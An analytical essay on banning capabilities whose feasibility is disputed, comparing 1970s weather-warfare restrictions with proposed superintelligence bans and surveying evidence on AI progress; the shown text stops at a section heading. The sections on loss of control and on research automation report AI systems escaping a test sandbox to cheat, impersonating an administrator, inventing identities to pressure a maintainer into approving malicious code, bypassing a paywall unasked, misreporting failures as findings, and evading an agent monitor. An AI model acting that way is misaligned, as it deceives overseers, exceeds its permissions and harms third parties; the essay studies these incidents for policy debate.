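# Regulating AI capabilities whose feasibility is disputed: lessons from early bans on weather warfare, cloning and heritable gene editing

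## What does it mean to ban a capability before anyone knows whether it can be built?

In July 1972 the United States government renounced any hostile use of climate modification techniques, which would deliberately alter the long-term weather of a region or the whole Earth. Nobody could do this at the time, but the pledge applied "even if their development were proved to be feasible in the future", according to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the subject. Campaigners now ask governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, although experts still disagree about whether or when anyone can build it. When is such a restriction justified, and what can governments learn from earlier bans on things that did not yet work?

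In July 1972, US officials promised the Senate that the government would not use climate modification as a weapon, and they repeated the promise in January 1974. Rear Admiral Thomas Davies of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recounted it at a hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War* (1974). The promise was a statement of policy, with no statute or treaty behind it. The government was not able to change the climate, and the promise did not cover weather modification, which it was already attempting. American aircraft had been seeding clouds over Southeast Asia since 1966 to make enemy supply routes impassable. In May 1972, President Nixon had put off any decision on the military use of such techniques, which kept the option open.

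### Kinds of ban

A preemptive ban is a legal prohibition that lawmakers adopt before anyone has shown that the forbidden thing works. When the thing is already in use, someone stands to lose from a ban, and lawmakers can examine what the thing has done. Both kinds of ban can be proposed in the same field. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a paper for the National Security Council in August 1974, Michael Guhin compared several possible agreements. One would have barred climate modification, artificial earthquakes and the steering of hurricanes, but allowed fog-clearing and local rainmaking. Guhin warned that critics would see the United States offering to give up "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". A broader option would also have barred rainmaking for hostile purposes, taking away a technique the military had already used.

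A moratorium is a prohibition meant to be temporary, ending on a date or when stated conditions are met. It can also be preemptive, since that word refers only to when a ban starts. The Statement on Superintelligence of late 2025 proposes a moratorium in this sense, although its text uses the word "prohibition". According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), some 68,000 people signed the statement, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The proposal sets no end date, so the ban would last indefinitely if scientists never agreed.

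A sunset clause has the opposite default, because it ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Maryland was the only American state to outlaw all weather modification, and its law expired on 1 September 1971. In his 1972 article *Weather Warfare*, the law professor Ray Jay Davis found no sign that the state had re-enacted it.

Legislators can also adopt a conditional rule, with restrictions that take effect only when a specified sign of the capability appears. For instance, they might require companies to halt training once an agreed test showed that a model could carry out most AI research unaided. Until then, the rule would require little of developers beyond testing. It would fail if the test missed the sign or if the capability emerged between tests.

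A ban can restrict use, possession, development, research or funding. ENMOD, the 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification, restricts only use. It has unlimited duration, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a guide from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The convention on biological weapons goes further by covering development, production and stockpiling, so a state can break it by keeping weapons it never uses.

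Senator Claiborne Pell wanted the ban to cover research. His draft treaty, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Weather Modification* (1974), barred research and experiments directed at environmental weapons but exempted peaceful work. Davies told the House that the techniques were mostly the same in war and peace, so the distinction would have depended on what the researchers intended. Davis reports that government witnesses had opposed an earlier version in 1972 because halting military research might delay the peaceful uses.

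Funding is the only target that a single legislature can control without a treaty or a new criminal law. In July 1972 the Senate accepted, without dissent, a rider from Senator Gaylord Nelson that would have cut off money for weather modification as a weapon. House negotiators objected that they had had no time to study its effects. The Senate gave way, and the spending bill became law without the rider.

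*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines several of these restrictions. It would bar states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. Because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce superintelligence, the treaty would also bar activities that materially advance towards it, and would allow only parties to own or operate the AI chips that might lead to it. Laws of this type often restrict precursor traits, meaning features they treat as steps towards a banned capability. *From Slaves to Synths?* mentions unrestricted self-learning, self-replication and the independent formation of goals as traits that a law might single out.

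### What the experts disagree about

A feasibility dispute is a disagreement among qualified people about whether, when or how reliably someone can achieve a capability. Each question requires different evidence, and people can easily switch from one to another mid-argument.

The feasibility of geophysical warfare was disputed. Gordon MacDonald, a scientist who had advised President Johnson, argued in 1968 that the key was to find instabilities in the environment, where adding a little energy would release vastly more. Davies thought the atmosphere and oceans were probably very stable. If Davies was right, many of the weapons MacDonald imagined could never exist. Government papers tended to express doubt about the short term. Guhin called steering storms mostly a theoretical possibility, and *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity*, by the Department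 of Defense, found in 1974 that nobody could alter the oceans, the solid earth or the ionosphere in a controlled way. The same study still supported continued research, in case a rival developed the capability first.

Much of the argument about superintelligence is about timing. Two people who agree that it is possible may still want very different laws today if one expects it in two years and the other in forty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends early work on problems that will arrive before superintelligence can help solve them, and on those where the chance to act will have passed by then. On this view, most work on nanotechnology can wait because the technology will probably come late.

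The dispute over rainmaking was about reliability. Nobody doubted that an aircraft could drop silver iodide into a cloud. The particles give supercooled water something to freeze on, and the freezing releases heat that helps the cloud produce rain or snow. But Davies pointed out that the method worked only on clouds that were more or less ready to rain anyway, and that nobody could say afterwards what an untreated cloud would have done. He judged the results of 25 years of trials almost uniformly ambiguous. At the same hearing, Representative Gilbert Gude cited a National Academy of Sciences panel that had found better statistical evidence for cloud seeding under certain conditions, so he and Davies could both have been right. Gude's own concern was closer to safety, because no one can flood only the military targets. Heritable gene editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or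 embryos used for pregnancy so that descendants can inherit the change, raises the safety question more sharply, since a technique may alter an embryo long before anyone can show that the child will be healthy.

The choice of rule depends partly on the kind of doubt. A ban on something impossible restricts only the related research that it happens to cover. A ban on something distant may burden people for decades before it prevents any harm, so a conditional rule looks more attractive. Where the doubt is about safety, a moratorium with stated conditions seems most suitable. The Statement on Superintelligence takes this form. Its scientific condition concerns safety and control, and presupposes that somebody might build superintelligence.

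### The Collingridge dilemma

Uncertainty about whether a capability can be built can be used to argue for or against banning it. Herman Pollack, a State Department official, told the Senate in July 1972 that it should not adopt Pell's resolution because the state of the technology was in doubt. By the next year he had changed his mind. In *Fulbright Letter—Pell Resolution*, a memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, he doubted that the position was still credible, partly because it did not answer Pell's point that governments should outlaw geophysical warfare before anyone developed the techniques.

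The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed or used, but it could not have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were plain and change was very hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a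 political cause, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it.

A preemptive ban comes even earlier. Cars already existed in 1908, whereas lawmakers who ban an unbuilt capability may not know whether it will ever have any effects. But the capability is about as easy to control as it will ever be, because nobody yet owns it or earns a living from it.

Collingridge thought prediction hopeless and advised governments to make corrigible decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should ban early, and a ban with a sunset clause meets his standard better than a permanent one. Yet the same advice counts against permitting a technology when building it is the step that nobody can reverse. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it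 without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says we cannot have. The objection seems logically right to me, but Collingridge's advice can still apply where rough forecasts exist, and Croy thinks they usually do.

The record since 1980 is also better than the most pessimistic reading suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators have often coped well with new technologies that posed dangers through familiar mechanisms, such as air pollution, and with systems like civil aviation, where engineers could build in several layers of precaution. Its list of hard cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", and general-purpose AI seems to be one.

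### What frontier AI is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term refers to different models as AI improves. Each one is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, a computer runs text through the network, compares its guess at the next fragment of a word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. To keep improving its guesses, the network has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Developers then have the model attempt tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and adjust the weights to make successful approaches more likely.

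Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which people in the field call "compute". More compute, together with more data and better methods, has tended to yield more capable models. Companies supply it by linking many thousands of specialised chips in data centres and running them for weeks or months. The draft treaty on superintelligence restricts the most advanced chips, partly because only a few firms can make them and inspectors can count them. A finished model is harder to contain, because running it takes far less compute than training it and anyone who has the file containing its weights can copy it.

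Developers train a model rather than program it line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do, and they sometimes miss abilities. A company may therefore not know beforehand whether its next model will cross a legal line.

Superintelligence would have to far exceed people across nearly the whole range of cognitive work. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but they fall well short of this because they do only one kind of task. Laws and proposals, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, define the term differently. Recursive self-improvement means AI designing better AI, which in turn designs better AI, with little human work. Improving a model takes ideas, code, experiments and judgement about the results. If a model can supply all of these, its successor may arrive sooner and do the same work better. Whether the cycle then speeds up or peters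 out depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how much a shortage of chips limits experiments. Recursive self-improvement differs only in degree from ordinary research that uses AI tools, which makes a law against it harder to draft.

### Four tests for past bans

Governments banned weather warfare, heritable gene editing and reproductive cloning (creating a child who is genetically almost identical to an existing person) before anyone had shown that they worked. The first test of each ban is what people gave up by obeying it, including benefits that never arrived, and what governments spent enforcing it. The second is durability. A ban on something nobody can do is easy to keep, so its age proves little until the capability exists and somebody has a reason to break the ban.

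The third test is the effect on research, especially legitimate work that uses the same methods as the banned activity. The last is fit with frontier AI, which depends on how many actors could build the capability, how much they stand to gain, and whether parties to a rule can verify that others are obeying it. Guhin noted in 1974 that many of the techniques existed only as concepts, so there was little basis for designing equipment to detect them. Verification is somewhat easier for AI in this respect, because the chips and data centres used to train frontier models already exist and inspectors could visit them.

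## How far do experts still disagree about what AI will be able to do?

The case for banning superintelligence rests on three predictions: that AI will exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that AI research will become self-accelerating, and that people will be unable to control the resulting systems. A person can accept one and doubt the others.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a Stanford course on the social and economic impact of AI, doubts all three, though he wants governments to test and approve the more powerful AI systems. His July 2026 article in Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, replies to Andrea Miotti, who had called in the same magazine for a treaty banning superintelligence. Kaplan argues that intelligence is not one measurable quantity, that improvement runs into limits, and that machines have no goals of their own. Much of the evidence on these arguments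 came out after he wrote.

### Will AI exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks?

Jerry Kaplan considers intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who distinguished linguistic, musical, spatial and other intelligences, and concludes that comparing machines with people makes little sense. He does not think benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, help much. A model can pass the bar exam, which largely tests recall of the law, without being competent to practise law.

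Results from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, partly support him. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), so which model is "more intelligent" depends on the kind of work.

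However, the prediction can come true even if there is no single scale of intelligence. AI only has to do better than people at one task after another until few are left, and researchers can test each task separately.

Epoch has tested leading models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave the models jobs such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, and a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models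 met the employee standard on any task in the next round, in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index.

This is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace the staff of a research institute, but weaker evidence about what it will be able to do in future. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt, so the test leaves out some of the work that AI does well. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score also rose by 17 points in about a month.

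The evidence from mathematics is very different. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month, none of the models that Epoch tested could do any of its tasks to the standard it expects of staff.

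In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had produced. The ease of checking answers probably explains much of the gap. A model can attempt a proof thousands of times while a computer rejects the wrong attempts, and developers can train models on the results of those checks, but nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research plan is good.

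Two of these researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are known for their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It asked readers to think of AI as something like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate species. People often took "normal" to mean unimpressive, so *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explained that it meant neither mundane nor predictable. Their claim was mainly about how fast society changes. AI may find a promising drug in a week, for instance, but the clinical trials will still take years. Narayanan made the same argument in October on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026), where the host presented him as someone who thinks past technologies provide a road map for this one.

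Their latest statements leave more room for a break with the past than the label suggests. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. Even then, he did not expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. So the best-known sceptics and the people who fear an imminent superintelligence are both watching for such a discontinuity.

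### Is AI research becoming self-accelerating?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

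The published part of the case depends heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

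Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain, but outsiders cannot test them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The finding that AI is accelerating its own development rests on this guess, which is also the part readers are least able to check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold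 confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The best evidence that AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research is secret, but METR's review makes the claim credible, though not established. METR took no payment, and it disclosed both the redactions and its worry that criticising them might jeopardise its future access. It also found that Anthropic's public account erred on the low side. In its August report, the company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already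 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For overall progress to double in speed, the researchers themselves must speed up by much more. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; she is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so if compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If algorithms used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate.

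Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with experiments held fixed, output rises only with the square root of labour. Two to three times the output therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten times because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

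The agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. The tenfold figure also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same gain in output would take about three to five times the labour, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

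Jerry Kaplan grants that AI systems might improve themselves autonomously and step by step, but he objects that no process improves for ever. A programmer can cut the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the page can never arrive before someone asks for it. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect AI research to reach its limit near human ability, and a process that levelled off far above human ability would still produce superintelligence.

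His argument is stronger when he describes AI that writes code as the latest stage in a long development, from assembly language through Fortran to plain English, in which a person always states what the program should do. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So METR has measured people doing research faster with AI, which is some way short of AI designing its successor unaided.

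In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating without human researchers. He now expects automation much sooner than he did, but has become only moderately more confident that runaway acceleration would follow. Such acceleration requires that better AI supply more research labour, that the extra labour add to total research effort, and that this effort improve AI by enough to keep the cycle speeding up. Recent experience suggests that better AI increases the supply of research labour more than he had thought.

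The doubtful step is from labour to effort, because even a thousand extra researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips. Progress has already doubled without hitting this obstacle. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims economists have made about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, in which case progress would have to wait for more hardware. METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

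### What forecasters expect

METR's assessment changed several forecasts within days. One of the largest changes came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. The six authors give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

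They used several methods to reach the new date. Extending the recent pace of improvement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from figures that Anthropic supplied, so one mistake there would shift many of the dates together, even though they appear to converge. The full model had also performed badly. They read METR's report as showing that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and in August Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They changed their dates before working out what was wrong with the model.

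Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that in January she had guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March one model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few long tasks left to separate strong models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, add that nobody knows what length of task would show that AI could replace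 a company's programmers.

Other people who revised their views still differ widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. These forecasts come from a few people who chose to publish, not from a survey of experts. Some of them also comment on one another's drafts, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did on Cotra's article, so any agreement among them should count for less than agreement among people working independently. Surveys of AI researchers from before November are also limited, because respondents had not seen the evidence that changed these forecasts.

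### Would people lose control?

Jerry Kaplan argues that computers have no intentions apart from their instructions, and that a superintelligent one would wait for someone to type something. He was writing the day after news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped from a secure test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against such behaviour and instructed the model to pursue advanced exploitation. The model exploited flaws in both companies' systems to cheat on the test, then completed its task and reported the results. Kaplan took this as proof of obedience, since the model did nothing else with its freedom.

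The same facts also support a more worrying interpretation. OpenAI meant to keep the model inside the test environment, but the model left because leaving helped with the task. It did not need a goal of its own to do this. Jerry Kaplan would reasonably call such a departure from the user's intentions a bug, but people who worry about control fear this kind of bug in a much more capable system.

Companies have since disclosed incidents that fit his account less well. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of their edits came from an account that copied the administrator's name but with one Cyrillic letter. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person, but he finds the incidents worrying. Bot Mutiny lists two more, both of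 which Anthropic has confirmed. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. In the other, Claude got round a paywall, without being asked to, to collect vote counts in Georgia for an internal statistics project.

In none of these cases was a model reported to have resisted people who were trying to shut it down, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm from its test. The models tended to get round restrictions that obstructed a task. Whether this tendency would become uncontrollable in a more capable model depends partly on how well people monitor the model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working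 systems, but METR has not verified this.

Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. Kapoor and colleagues would rather not rely on alignment alone. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever any one developer does, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand misuse and accidents, the most neglected defence. The two groups disagree partly about how much warning people would get, since resilience takes years to build and offers little protection if Christiano's dates are right.

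### Evidence and definitions

New observations could settle some of these disputes. A second evaluator could examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and METR could repeat its measurements at OpenAI and Google. If progress kept accelerating while companies could add little compute, the bottleneck that Davidson still considers plausible would look unlikely. If progress slowed, the forecasts for 2027 would lose their main support. For open-ended work, the useful test is to give each new generation of models the same tasks and mix their output with human work, without telling the graders which is which. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials regularly. If expert reviewers began to accept the papers, it would be hard to argue that AI excels only where a computer can check the answer.

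Whether people can control AI is harder to test, because only a disaster would settle the question. Researchers can gather weaker evidence by checking whether models break out of their restrictions less often as they improve, and whether monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that people should call frontier AI "super intelligence". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026) asks whether the newest Claude model is an artificial general intelligence, defined as one as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". Lifland and colleagues require the level of top experts on virtually all tasks, which no model has reached. Depending on the definition,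 Fable 5.2 is already superintelligent, nearly as good as an expert, or well below the required level, and all three verdicts are compatible with the same test results.

Whether a company has crossed an AI safety threshold can depend on a single word. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had, but because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the act's sponsors have already described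 today's models in those terms.

More benchmark results would not resolve disagreements that come from competing definitions. Experts would first have to agree on the list of tasks, whom to compare AI with (average workers, experts or the best in the world) and how much human help to allow. They could then apply each definition to one existing model, such as Fable 5.2. If their verdicts still differed, they could argue about how well the model had done a particular task.

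## What happened to weather warfare after it was banned?

When governments negotiated ENMOD in the 1970s, the only kind of weather warfare that existed was cloud seeding, which the United States had used over Indochina for more than five years to wash out enemy supply routes. The treaty also had to deal with the weapons that frightened people most, such as steered hurricanes and artificial earthquakes, which were still only ideas.

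### Operation Popeye

The cloud seeding, best known as Operation Popeye, targeted the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the mostly unpaved roads through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. The monsoon soaked these roads every year until trucks could barely use them. American planners wanted to keep the ground saturated for longer, start landslides beside the roads and wash away river crossings. In a trial in October 1966, a team supervised by a naval weapons laboratory seeded clouds over Laos 56 times and reported that more than 85 per cent of the clouds responded.

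Regular flights began in March 1967. Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster described them to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations at a secret hearing in March 1974, and the committee published the testimony two months later. Crews based in Thailand looked for rising air inside clouds and dropped cartridges of silver or lead iodide into it. By the last mission, on 5 July 1972, they had flown 2,602 sorties and used 47,409 cartridges. The programme cost about $3.6 million a year, or $21.6 million in all, according to Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975). Soyster gave the low cost as one reason to continue it.

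The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. It calculated this from the number of cartridges and the properties of the air, because there were too few weather stations to measure the rain. Soyster also showed the senators that sensors in eastern Laos had detected over 9,000 enemy movements a week on the trail at the beginning of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. But the monsoon cut traffic every year, and of the two sharpest weekly falls that June, one came in the busiest week of seeding and the other during a typhoon.

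Reconnaissance that month confirmed serious water damage on 46 of the 329 stretches of road that the extra rain could have reached. Nobody could tell how many of the 46 would have flooded anyway. Soyster himself called the results "limited and unverifiable". Dennis Doolin, the Pentagon official responsible for East Asia, said that seeding had possibly added two inches of rain in a place that was getting 21, and he doubted that he would have noticed the difference if he had been standing underneath.

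Doolin had learned of the programme from a newspaper column, although it took place in his own area of responsibility. In April 1972 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, told the Senate that the United States had never done such a thing over North Vietnam. He corrected this in January 1974, saying he had only just found out. In 1972 an interagency panel studying American policy on weather modification asked the Pentagon about Southeast Asia, but the Pentagon refused to answer because the information was classified. The officials considering a ban therefore could not examine the only wartime evidence.

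Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, traces the Senate's demand for a ban to press reports such as Seymour Hersh's article in The New York Times on 3 July 1972. The last seeding flight was two days later. ENMOD opened for signature almost five years after that, so it could not have ended the only campaign of weather warfare that the United States is known to have fought.

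### The weapons people feared

Senator Pell told the Pentagon's witnesses that he feared what might follow once governments accepted rainmaking, not rainmaking itself. He asked whether someone would learn to create and aim a typhoon, or to set off an earthquake with an underground charge.

Gordon MacDonald gave the senators a longer list. Engineers had already triggered earthquakes by pumping fluid underground at the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, and he believed that understanding the process better would make it possible to generate tsunamis. An attacker might also remove the ozone over a chosen region, or melt the underside of the Antarctic ice so that it slid into the sea. He said none of this existed yet, apart from a limited ability to increase rain. He wanted a treaty "before those technologies develop". He warned that a country could use them in secret because the victims would blame nature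 for the drought or flood.

MacDonald had explained in 1968 that such weapons would be hard to build because a moderate Atlantic hurricane may draw more than 1,000 megatons of energy from the sea, too much for anyone to overpower. He therefore looked to instabilities, which he thought might lead to weapons in ten to fifty years.

Other witnesses were more cautious. MacDonald noted his disagreement with Pierre St. Amand, a Navy scientist who had testified just before him and saw less progress in understanding earthquakes. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor who had studied weather modification for years, reported that hurricane researchers disliked the word "steering". At best they might be able to spread a storm out, so that it struck 75 miles of coast at 85 knots instead of 50 miles at 100. He assumed that steering might become possible in time, but stressed that he had no technical information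 about it. Colonel Albert Kaehn, from the Pentagon's research office, said that as far as he knew the military was working on fog and cumulus clouds, not typhoons, earthquakes or ice caps.

The witnesses broadly agreed about what people could do in 1974 but differed about what would be possible decades later. MacDonald's fifty-year period ended in 2018. Jarose (2024) notes in *A Sleeping Giant?* that states never developed ways to create artificial natural disasters for use in war. This may be because the sceptics were right about the science, or because governments lost interest.

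### From the Senate to the General Assembly

On 11 July 1973, the Senate voted 82 to 10 to adopt Pell's resolution calling for a treaty. The administration had opposed the resolution and six months later had still not given a substantive reply.

According to Jarose, the government had privately accepted that manipulating the weather was of limited military use, so giving up the research would be no great loss. The Pentagon still wanted to be able to make fog or rain for tactical purposes, so in 1974 the Secretary of Defense's office proposed that any treaty should apply only to effects that were "long-lasting, widespread or severe". The same words, in a different order, became the threshold in ENMOD.

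The United States and the Soviet Union agreed at their Moscow summit in July 1974 to discuss the dangers of environmental warfare. The Soviet government then surprised the Americans by taking the subject to the United Nations. Its ambassador, Malik, described holes in the ozone layer, melted ice caps and fields of sound at sea that could drive sailors mad. The Soviet draft treaty would have barred states from developing such techniques as well as using them, and its list of forbidden acts also included burning vegetation and altering rivers to cause floods.

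The General Assembly sent the draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva by 126 votes to none. The United States and four other countries abstained. US officials told Worldview they were not sure a convention was the best approach and did not know whether this one would forbid clearing fog so that aircraft could land.

It is unclear how the two governments settled their differences, but on 21 August 1975 they presented identical drafts in Geneva. The drafts no longer banned development or mentioned burning and flooding. Several delegations complained that the remaining examples were too fanciful, and West Germany's delegate wanted to avoid the impression that they were discussing science fiction. After another year of negotiation, the General Assembly adopted the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Vöneky lists the opponents as Albania, Ecuador, Grenada,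 Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia.

ENMOD came into force on 5 October 1978. The US Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0 on 28 November 1979, according to *Environmental Modification Convention*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. Ten senators had been opposed in 1973. By 1979 the treaty required very little of the United States, which could continue all its research and had no such weapons to give up.

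### What the treaty prohibits

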